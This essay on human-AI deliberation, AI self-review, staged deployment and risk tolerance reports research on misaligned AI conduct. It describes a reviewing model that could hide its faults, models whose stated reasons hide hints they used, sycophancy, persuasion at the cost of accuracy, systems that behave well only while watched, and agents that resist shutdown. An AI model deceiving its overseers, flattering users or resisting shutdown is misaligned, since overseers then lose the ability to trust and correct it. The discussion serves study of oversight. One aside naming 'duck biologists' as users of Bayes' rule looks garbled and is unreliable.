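An AI system advising one person on a decision usually gives a finished recommendation, which the person can accept or reject. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this. People who see a recommendation rarely think the case through, so they follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. They may also agree with only part of the system's reasoning and have no way to say so.

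Ma and colleagues built an alternative, Deliberative AI, which breaks a decision into dimensions. In their experiment, people predicted whether an applicant would win a place on a graduate programme, using dimensions such as academic excellence and research ability. The person says how much each dimension raises or lowers the applicant's chances and gives evidence. A prediction model trained on data about applicants supplies the system's assessment of each dimension. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns these assessments into a conversation. It identifies where the two sides differ, prompts the person to justify their assessment, presents arguments for the system's, and may change the system's estimate. The person can then revise their own assessment before making a final prediction.

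Ma and colleagues recruited people who had been admitted to a graduate programme at least once. The researchers chose borderline applicants so that both people and the model were right only about 50 to 55 percent of the time. Some participants worked alone, some received a recommendation with an explanation, and some deliberated. Those who deliberated predicted more accurately than those who received an explanation, and they relied on the system more appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

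Appropriate reliance matters so much on hard cases because it can make an AI system useful even when its answers are barely better than chance. For example, if the system answers 52 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who always follows it will also get 52 right, and someone who always does the opposite will get 48. But a person who can tell its good arguments from its bad ones well enough to follow 70 percent of its right answers and overrule 70 percent of its wrong ones will get 70 right (0.7 × 52 + 0.7 × 48).

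The experiment was exploratory, and its choice of cases limits what a hospital can conclude from it. Ma and colleagues say that deliberation may be unnecessary when one side is already very good at the task. If the agent read patients' records far better than the pharmacist did, a discussion would mostly give the pharmacist chances to talk it out of correct answers. Deliberation also takes time, so the hospital would not want a debate about each of the morning's forty requests, but it might want one about the two that the agent and the pharmacist classify differently.

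Some simpler methods also make people think before they agree. For example, the pharmacist can write down a decision before seeing the agent's, or the agent can be made to answer slowly. Earlier studies reviewed by Ma and colleagues found that such methods reduce people's reliance on AI, sometimes too much. In *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose building doubt into the conversation. The person sketches an idea, the model puts it into words, and both look for evidence against it before revising it. They worry that a person and a fluent model will otherwise confirm each other's views, and so appear to agree while understanding less. Their method is a proposal with hypotheses to test, so Ma and colleagues' experiment remains the better evidence that arguing with an AI system helps.

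### Claude's objections to a report about Claude

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked one of its own models to review a draft assessment of the danger its models posed. The company publishes such assessments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The review takes up about two pages of the section on that risk.

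The reviewer was an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the section assesses. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave it access to internal documents, company code and Slack channels. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, omitted any of it or redacted too much. Claude took 24 minutes. It began its review by saying that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section candid and largely faithful to the record.

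Claude then made three criticisms. First, one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, the argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests used to evaluate models had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude rated among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details.

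The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The rating alone did not show this disagreement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models repeats the rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents, but its summary does not mention a dispute.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair, printed them, and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time. Claude's objections therefore had roughly the effect of a dissenting opinion in a court. They informed the public and may influence the next report, but they did not change this one. Claude had only 24 minutes for its review, near the end of the process, so its objections could hardly have done more. If Anthropic wanted them to count as deliberation, it could ask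 for them while there was still time to revise the report, or commit to answering each of them in the next one.

Anthropic has also asked its models about the rules they are trained on. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it hopes the model will have. While writing it, staff asked earlier Claude models and outside experts for comments. The constitution says that training on the document shapes Claude's opinion of it, so Anthropic does not treat Claude's approval as strong evidence that the document is right. It also says Claude's disagreement could lead the company to change its decisions.

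People can support requesting and publishing Claude's objections without agreeing about what Claude is. Some will think that an AI system might have interests and that fairness requires hearing them. Others will think that it has none, but that a program that can read every relevant Slack channel in 24 minutes is useful for finding mistakes. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, because people agree on the practice but not on the reasons for it.

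### Flattery, persuasion and deference

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define AI-assisted deliberation as help with thinking through information and reaching decisions that people endorse on reflection. They compare it to the help a busy executive gets from a staff of advisers. The advisers improve the executive's decisions, but they can also easily manipulate the executive, deliberately or by accident. Critch and Krueger add that nobody has a working definition of "misleading" to test an AI adviser against.

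Flattery is the easiest failure to miss because the discussion seems to be going well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human respondents did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. This matters for a method that relies on an AI adviser to change its mind, because when Deliberative AI moves toward a person's estimate, the person may have made a good argument or merely insisted. The hospital could test for this by having a pharmacist defend decisions known to be wrong and recording how often the agent gives way.

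An AI system can be persuasive without being accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that most increased the models' persuasiveness also tended to make their claims less accurate. One effective method was to fill answers with factual claims, some of which were false. A group that judged an AI adviser by how many people it persuaded might therefore choose a less accurate one. Similarly, training an AI mediator to write statements that people endorse does not ensure that the statements describe the situation correctly, so somebody has to check them.

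People can defer to an AI system even when nothing is wrong with it. A pharmacist who has seen the agent get 300 renewals right will naturally give the 301st less attention. Deliberation counteracts this only while the pharmacist takes the argument seriously, and a required discussion can become a button the pharmacist clicks without thinking. Critch and Krueger also raise a slower danger, that people who come to rely on AI systems for help with their decisions may trust one another less. In the hospital, the doctors and pharmacists might each consult the agent and stop talking to each other. They would then take longer to discover that they meant different things by a safe renewal.

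### A judge in its own case

When an AI system reviews its own safety, the strength of its verdict as evidence depends on whether the verdict is favourable. Suppose Anthropic's staff put the probability that Claude was misaligned at 0.10. Suppose also that an aligned Claude would approve a sound report with a probability of 0.90, and a misaligned Claude, which would want the report released, with a probability of 0.95. Under Bayes' rule, which duck biologists use to learn from new data, a favourable review would raise the staff's estimate from 0.10 to about 0.105. These figures are invented, but whatever the exact numbers, both kinds of Claude would probably approve the report, so approval hardly distinguishes between them.

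Criticism is more useful when people can check it. Records can show whether tests leaked into the training data, regardless of Claude's motives for raising the issue. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside blogger thezvi worried that a developer who knows which alignment tests it will use is likely to end up with models that do well on them, and noted that Claude's review raised the same concern. Still, a misaligned reviewer could criticise small things to appear candid and keep quiet about a large one, so Claude's three valid objections do not rule out a fourth that it withheld.

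Anthropic has had better results from asking Claude to report on other people's misconduct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a human should review the conversation. At a setting that wrongly flags 1 percent of conversations, the system caught 78 percent of those that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. The classifier is also an AI system, so both could have missed the same cases. The results also measure only how well Claude detects misuse by users. Claude has much less reason to protect a user than to protect itself, so they are weak evidence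 of how well it would report its own misconduct.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is an independent reviewer. Anthropic published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with two reviews, one by other members of its staff and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside reviewers are willing to object, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the automation of research, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

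METR reviewed the August section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

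Neither reviewer had both independence and access to the underlying record. Claude could read the company's internal messages but had a stake in the result, while Jurkovic and colleagues had less of a stake but worked from the report alone. After engaging them, Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews. Until some reviewer has both, a model's self-review is best used as a list of places for an independent person to look.

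### What people may delegate

People have long relied on experts they cannot fully check. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, which governs agencies such as environmental and financial regulators. Congress creates an agency because the agency will know more about its field than legislators do. For the same reason, legislators and judges have trouble telling whether it is doing its job, and it may drift toward its own aims or those of the industry it regulates. Caputo sees the same two problems, unequal knowledge and diverging aims, when people ask AI systems to help govern AI.

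The first legal safeguard is to limit the power being granted. Under a 1928 Supreme Court decision, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. On questions of major importance, Congress must be especially explicit about the powers it delegates. By analogy, it would be improper to instruct an AI system to "decide how safe is safe enough", but it might be acceptable to tell it to "propose a limit that keeps bad renewals below one in 500, and show the calculation". Because lives depend on them, Caputo suggests keeping matters such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI for humans, or at least under close human instruction.

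The second answer is procedure. A judge may be unable to tell whether an agency chose the right limit on a pollutant, but can still tell whether it considered the whole record, gave reasons and answered the public's comments. The reasons must be the ones the agency acted on, not a justification its lawyers wrote later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and let affected people respond, partly because those people often know things the experts do not. Caputo would place similar duties on AI systems that take part in governance, including taking account of human comments.

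The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to transfer to AI systems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answers to test questions and examined cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in only 39 percent. Those models are old by now, but the result shows that the plausible reasons a model gives can differ from its actual ones. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually give people a better view of an AI system's reasons than they have ever had of an official's. Until then, requiring an AI system to explain itself will give people an explanation they can argue with, which has some value, but not necessarily the true one.

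Caputo applies these ideas to setting thresholds for when a developer must conduct a comprehensive risk evaluation. Under clear guidance, an AI system could do the research and propose a figure, which an accountable human would accept or reject. An AI system could also decide how to divide effort in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as it explains its choices and a human approves any very large shift. Caputo presents these ideas as preliminary. The American doctrines are also changing, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended its long-standing practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them.

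The red-teaming example needs one more restriction when the model allocating the testers is also the model under test, or is closely related to it. A misaligned model could steer testers away from the areas where it behaves badly and give a good reason for each choice. In the hospital, the agent might reasonably draft the drug list, estimate how many rechecks the pharmacist needs to do and summarise patients' comments. The group should still approve the list, and someone other than the agent should choose which renewals the pharmacist rechecks.

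## When it is safe to act on a provisional agreement

A unanimous, well-argued agreement can still be dangerous to carry out. The cycle depends on people correcting their mistakes after they act, so before acting they need good reason to think they will be able to. For example, the hospital's agreement might contain a fault that nobody has noticed by the day the agent starts work.

It is safe to let an AI agent act on a provisional agreement when four conditions hold. Someone has to notice a fault while the harm is still small. That person, or someone they can reach, needs the authority and time to stop the agent. People have to be able to repair what the agent did. Because all this takes time, the worst loss the agent could cause in the meantime has to be one the parties can bear.

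### How each condition can fail

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. Reversibility fails if the agent posts a letter about a patient's HIV treatment to an old address, where a former landlord reads it. The error affects only one patient, and the hospital hears about it that afternoon and turns off the letters at once, but it can't undo the disclosure.

Now suppose the agent also orders the clinic's drugs, and the supplier lets customers cancel any order for 2 percent of its price. Every order appears in the accounts within a minute, and a manager can cancel it. The group considers the orders reversible because it is thinking of orders for about 5,000 dollars. If the agent added five zeros to one of these, the order would be for 500 million dollars and would cost 10 million to cancel. The group has not capped the possible loss, and a spending limit would do so.

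*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows why such a bound matters. Its agent can act or abstain in each new situation. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as situations become less familiar. If situations can be unfamiliar enough, an agent that always acts the first time has an infinite expected loss, however careful it is afterwards. Many standard learning algorithms do act the first time, because they start by trying every option once.

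A fault can also be small, repairable and easy to stop, yet go unnoticed. The agent might take two days longer to handle requests from patients who write in a second language. No single delay looks unusual, so the pattern appears only when somebody compares a year's records by language.

Finally, the pharmacist might notice a bad renewal at six on a Friday evening, when only the computing department can suspend the agent and the department is closed until Monday. The agent would then repeat the error all weekend. Even with the authority to suspend it, the pharmacist might not do so if they expect complaints from doctors who would have to do the paperwork themselves again. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, describe two ways people lose control of an AI system that is not resisting them: they trust it too much, or its decisions become too numerous or complex to check.

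In practice, the conditions can partly make up for one another. Few actions are perfectly reversible, but some irreversibility is tolerable if the possible loss is tightly limited. For example, a hospital may accept that the agent will occasionally send a letter to the wrong address, as human clerks do, if the hospital can keep the number of misdirected letters very low.

### The value of keeping an option open

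People who cannot undo an action have a reason to wait before taking it, even when it looks worthwhile on average. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) expressed this reason mathematically. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose the road would bring 1 unit of benefit this decade and 9 in the next, so building now is worth 10. The forest brings nothing this decade, and in the next it will be worth either 2 or 14, with equal probability. The planners will know which by then. A planner who uses averages values the forest at 8, which is less than the road's 9, and therefore expects to build next decade anyway and builds now. But a planner who waits can build if the forest turns out to be worth 2 and keep it if it is worth 14. Waiting is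 therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 14 = 11.5, which is more than 10. Henry proved that, in general, replacing uncertain values with their averages leads people to make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calculates option value as the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made on present averages. Here it is 11.5 − 9 = 2.5. Fisher treated this as equivalent to the option value that financial economists use, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The 2.5 is the value of learning, given that the forest is still standing. The net advantage of waiting over building now is only 1.5 (11.5 − 10), because waiting also gives up some benefit this decade. Bernanke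 (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned the comparison into a rule that firms should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

The result holds only if building is irreversible and the planners will learn more before next decade. If they could remove the road and restore the forest at no cost, they would build at once, collect the 1 unit, and still choose freely next decade, for a total of 12.5. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly concludes that uncertainty does not affect when firms make investments they can reverse. If the planners would learn nothing by next decade, the option value would be zero and they should build now.

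In the forest example, people get the information simply by waiting. But much of what people need to know about an AI system comes only from using it. Similarly, Liaw and Plaut's agent learns nothing about an action by abstaining from it. A hospital that waited a year would not have discovered the misread appointments. Limited action is a compromise in which people give up a little of the option to get information that waiting would not provide.

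### A first stage in numbers

Suppose a developer could release a system to everyone at once. With probability 0.95 the system is sound and brings a gain of 10. With probability 0.05 it has a serious fault and causes a loss of 100. The expected value of full release is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a developer choosing between full release and none would release it.

The developer could instead start with a stage that exposes 5 percent of both outcomes, so that it brings a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 5. If there is a fault, the stage reveals it with probability d, the detection probability. The developer then widens the release unless it has seen a fault. A sound system still brings 10 in the end. A faulty one costs 5 in the first stage, plus another 95 if the stage fails to reveal the fault. The plan is worth

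0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × [5 + 95 × (1 − d)] = 4.5 + 4.75d,

less the cost of delay. At d = 0.8 this comes to 8.3. At d = 1 it is 9.25, just short of the 9.5 the developer could expect if it knew about any fault beforehand. At d = 0 it is 4.5, and the developer has delayed for nothing.

If the delay loses a tenth of the gains from the wider release, or about 0.9, the first stage is worthwhile only when d is above 0.19. That should be easy to achieve for many ordinary faults, but d may be close to zero for a misaligned system that behaves well while people watch it closely.

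A first stage can also make a plan worth trying when doing it all at once would be too risky. If the probability of a fault were 0.10, full release would be worth −1, so the developer should refuse it. The staged plan would be worth −1 + 9.5d, or 6.6 at d = 0.8.

The formula assumes that a sound system never causes a false alarm, that stopping always works, and that the first stage limits the loss to 5 percent. The table gives the plan's value when one assumption fails, before subtracting losses from delay.

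| Change to the example (d = 0.8 unless stated) | Value of the staged plan |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| A fault causes the whole loss of 100 in the first stage, and nobody can undo it | 4.5 |
| A fault would cost 1,000 instead of 100 | −2.5 |
| The first stage cannot reveal a fault (d = 0) | 4.5 |
| Attempts to stop a faulty system fail half the time | 6.4 |
| One sound system in five causes a false alarm, and the developer abandons it | 6.5 |

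When the possible loss is 1,000, full release would be worth −40.5 on average. Staging improves on that a great deal, but the developer should still not begin. Even when the average is positive, people may reasonably refuse a small chance of an extreme loss. They must decide separately how small that chance has to be.

### An agent with access to its own off switch

The example treats a failure to stop as bad luck, but an AI agent might also cause one, because an agent with a fixed goal usually cannot reach it once switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

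Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a game in which a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, who knows what the action is worth. They prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good for the robot as either alternative. If the robot believes that the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the human will block the action only when it is bad.

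*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the result with an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. As far as the assistant knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

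Human error makes asking less valuable, and it matters most when the assistant is confident. Suppose Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer at random. For the assistant above, asking remains better until she is wrong about 31 percent of the time. Now suppose the assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice is wrong just over 1 percent of the time, asking becomes the worse choice.

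Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait is σ²r − |μ|c. Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the value, σ² is the variance of that estimate, r measures how much more readily the human allows better actions, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot with no uncertainty will wait only for a human who never errs. As an example of when not to wait, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

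Making an agent as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use, so designers cannot solve the problem that way. Not every agent will value the information it would get by asking, either. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information that could mislead it. *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. More patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

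An agent may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. New code crashes an old computer, while old code on a new computer merely fails. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair can achieve an average payoff of at most 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, they average 1.75. So an assistant that fully shares the human's aims can still do better by sometimes bypassing the human. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, but limited communication can make it defer less than it would with none.

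Asking is useful only if the human responds to it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its operator cannot see. Taking an item quickly from the shelf has a payoff of 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is broken, so the average payoff is 49 and the operator would approve the move even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would not change the decision, so the robot does not ask, and the stack falls. If both understand a question as a warning, the robot asks and the operator stops it. The hospital could adopt the same convention, so that the pharmacist opens the record whenever the agent asks and never approves a request just because most requests are fine.

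Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to repeated decisions, in which the agent chooses whether to ask and the human chooses whether to check. They prove that if the two sides' incentives are linked in a particular way, and asking is a burden on the agent, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. But the human in their game cannot override an agent that chooses not to ask. All these results are about agents whose interests coincide with the human's or are closely tied to them. People cannot assume this about a system that may be misaligned, so the hospital's off switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cutting its access to the records system.

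### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

The pharmacist cannot check every renewal, so the agent has to recognise some of the dangerous ones. An agent that learns only by trying things cannot do this safely. Suppose one untried action leads to permanently good results and another to permanently bad ones, with no sign of which is which. The agent can only guess. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A mentor who knows the answer removes the need to guess, but an agent that always asks saves no work.

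Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether an agent can stay safe while asking for help less and less often. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes the probabilities. Its performance is measured by the gap between the mentor's overall chance and its own.

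They assume that if the mentor's choice is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the possible difference in safety growing in proportion to how far apart the two situations are. Even so, their first theorem shows that for any agent whose questions become a vanishing share of its decisions, there are worst cases in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right answer. Asking about one region gives the agent no information about the others, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

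Their second theorem applies when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes are recoverable. In that case, there is an algorithm for which both the gap and the share of decisions on which it asks for help shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The algorithm follows whichever pattern fits the mentor's past answers, but asks for help when the present case is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action that pattern recommends. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's later paper shows that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor when some mistakes are permanent.

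An agent with a good teacher can become mostly independent without first causing the disasters it needs to avoid, if it can tell when it needs help. Despite this guarantee, Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. In the later paper, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would allow about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten.

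The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a case is. The hospital's agent failed at this, because the appointments it misread gave it no reason to ask. The mentor also has to be safe almost always, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application where no such mentor exists. Liaw and Plaut found a way for an agent to learn without a mentor by acting only in fairly familiar cases, but they prove that it has no safe way to learn if every case is far from familiar.

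### The cost of waiting

These models usually assign a value of zero to doing nothing, so caution appears to do little harm. But a patient whose renewal comes too late may have a stroke, which is as irreversible as any error by the agent. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD similarly notes that the benefits people give up, like the money they spend on a policy, may be impossible to recover. The cautious option is therefore not necessarily the one that keeps other options open.

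Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this objection furthest. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will die without it. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, someone with 40 years left would raise their life expectancy to 42 years by accepting a 97 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years (0.03 × 1,400 = 42).

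The calculation counts only people who already exist. Waiting looks much better if it also counts later generations, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing and a delay would not. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The argument for haste would also weaken if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence.

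Even Bostrom leaves room for a pause. According to the part of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Much of the disagreement is about what people would learn in the extra years. By Fisher's formula, a delay has no option value if nobody learns how to make the systems safer during it.

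The best reply to the objection is to apply the four conditions to waiting too. People can usually end a delay whenever they choose, and the clinic loses a limited amount each week without the agent. But the harm from waiting is hard to see, because nobody files an incident report about a late renewal that the agent would have made on time. The hospital should therefore count the patients who run out of tablets under the paper system before it decides that waiting another eight weeks is harmless. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open can fail when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later, as a patient with no tablets left would be.

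### Small steps that add up

A series of steps can be irreversible even if each one is easy to undo. Suppose the agent saves five hours of pharmacists' time a week in each clinic. When only one clinic uses it, the hospital can return that clinic to paper in an afternoon. When twenty use it, the hospital could return the last one to paper just as easily, but returning all twenty would take another hundred hours of work a week, or nearly three full-time pharmacists, whom it would first have to recruit and train.

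Risks accumulate in the same way. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to shrink towards zero. Their agents need a rough estimate of how many decisions they will make, and become stricter about acting without asking as that number rises. In the later paper, with one feature, an agent that makes a hundred times as many decisions may act without asking only when a case is ten times closer to a familiar one.

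The hospital can follow the same principle by judging each extension on how hard it would be to undo everything since the start, and on the total risk up to the end of the planned expansion. It could also return one clinic to paper for a day now and then to check that staff can still work that way. These measures do not help with effects spread across many institutions. Even if every hospital in a country keeps within sensible limits, the country may train too few pharmacists to reverse the change. No single hospital could see this from its own records, so only people deliberating at the scale of rules could notice it in time.

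### Harm to people outside the agreement

The worked example counted all gains and losses equally, whoever received them. If the developer gets the whole gain of 10 but other people bear 90 of the possible loss of 100, immediate release is worth 9 to the developer and the staged plan at d = 0.8 is worth 9.38. The first stage is therefore worth only 0.38 to the developer, compared with 3.8 to everyone together. If the delay reduces the developer's payoff by 0.9, the developer will reasonably skip a precaution that society would want it to take.

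Economists find the same pattern in land development. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that private investors invest more than is best for society when their investment imposes environmental costs. If a public authority can control only when they invest, not how much, it should make them wait until those costs have fallen.

A more direct remedy is to make the parties pay for the harm they cause to others, so that they count the full 100 when they decide. This works only if the victims can identify who harmed them and the developer has enough money to compensate them. A second remedy is to include outsiders in the agreement, as the hospital did with its patients' representative. Neither remedy works for people who are not yet born, because they can neither object nor collect compensation. For harms that might fall on them, the parties should insist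 on tighter bounds than they would accept for themselves.

Including outsiders also has a practical benefit for the insiders. When the agent renews a prescription it should have refused, the first person to notice may be a pharmacist in the town who knows that the patient has just come out of hospital. If that pharmacist has no part in the agreement and no number to call, the hospital will be less likely to catch such errors in the first stage than it thinks.

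## How a good-enough level of risk is set

Releasing an AI system in stages makes a large loss less likely but still possible, so the parties have to decide on a risk tolerance. This is the highest probability of a given harm that they will accept, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold, by contrast, is an ability that triggers stronger precautions once an AI system has it, such as the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon. AI developers have published many capability thresholds but hardly any risk tolerances.

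The hospital faces the same choice on a small scale. Suppose its group will accept one serious injury per 100,000 renewals. One clinic would need more than ten years to make that many renewals, so the group can't check this limit in eight weeks by counting injuries. It can count bad renewals instead. If the pharmacists believe that about one bad renewal in 200 seriously injures somebody, the limit becomes one bad renewal in 500 (1/200 × 1/500 = 1/100,000). A pharmacist can at least begin to check that in eight weeks. But the new limit is only as reliable as the one-in-200 estimate, which comes from the pharmacists' experience.

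### Why developers test for ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why developers make a similar substitution. The risk from a model depends on what it can do, how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A developer can test the model's abilities, but the other factors are much harder to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody has all the information. Companies know how people use their models, while governments have the intelligence about possible attackers. The paper therefore recommends that a company choose a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

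The computing power used to train a model is even easier to measure. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to select models for closer scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a first filter but would not base a release decision on it, because computing power is a poor indicator of a model's abilities and a worse indicator of its risk.

Most developers have set capability thresholds without first choosing a risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists the lack of well-defined tolerances among the main defects of company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25 percent on defining tolerances that outsiders can verify. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a good test for a threshold, which is that several evaluators with the same resources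 should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

A threshold set without deciding how much risk is acceptable can be too strict or too lax. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely the harm was. A company that does this might restrict a model that hardly any attacker could obtain. It might also set its thresholds for hacking and persuasion at very different levels of risk without noticing, and spend most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. Risk can also rise without any change in a model's test scores. If twice as many groups plan attacks next year, the same model will be roughly twice as dangerous.

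### From a tolerated risk to a test

People need a risk model to turn a tolerance into a threshold. A risk model is an account of the steps that lead from an AI system's abilities to harm, and even a very simple one shows the difficulties. Suppose that 20 groups a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack, and that the parties will tolerate an added risk from AI of 1 in 1,000 a year. At such small probabilities, the added risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in each attempt's chance of success. To stay within that tolerance, AI must not raise each attempt's chance of success by more than 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

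All these figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. The last row of the table also assumes that an attempt without AI succeeds one time in 1,000.

| Change to the example | Greatest tolerable rise in an attempt's chance of success, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
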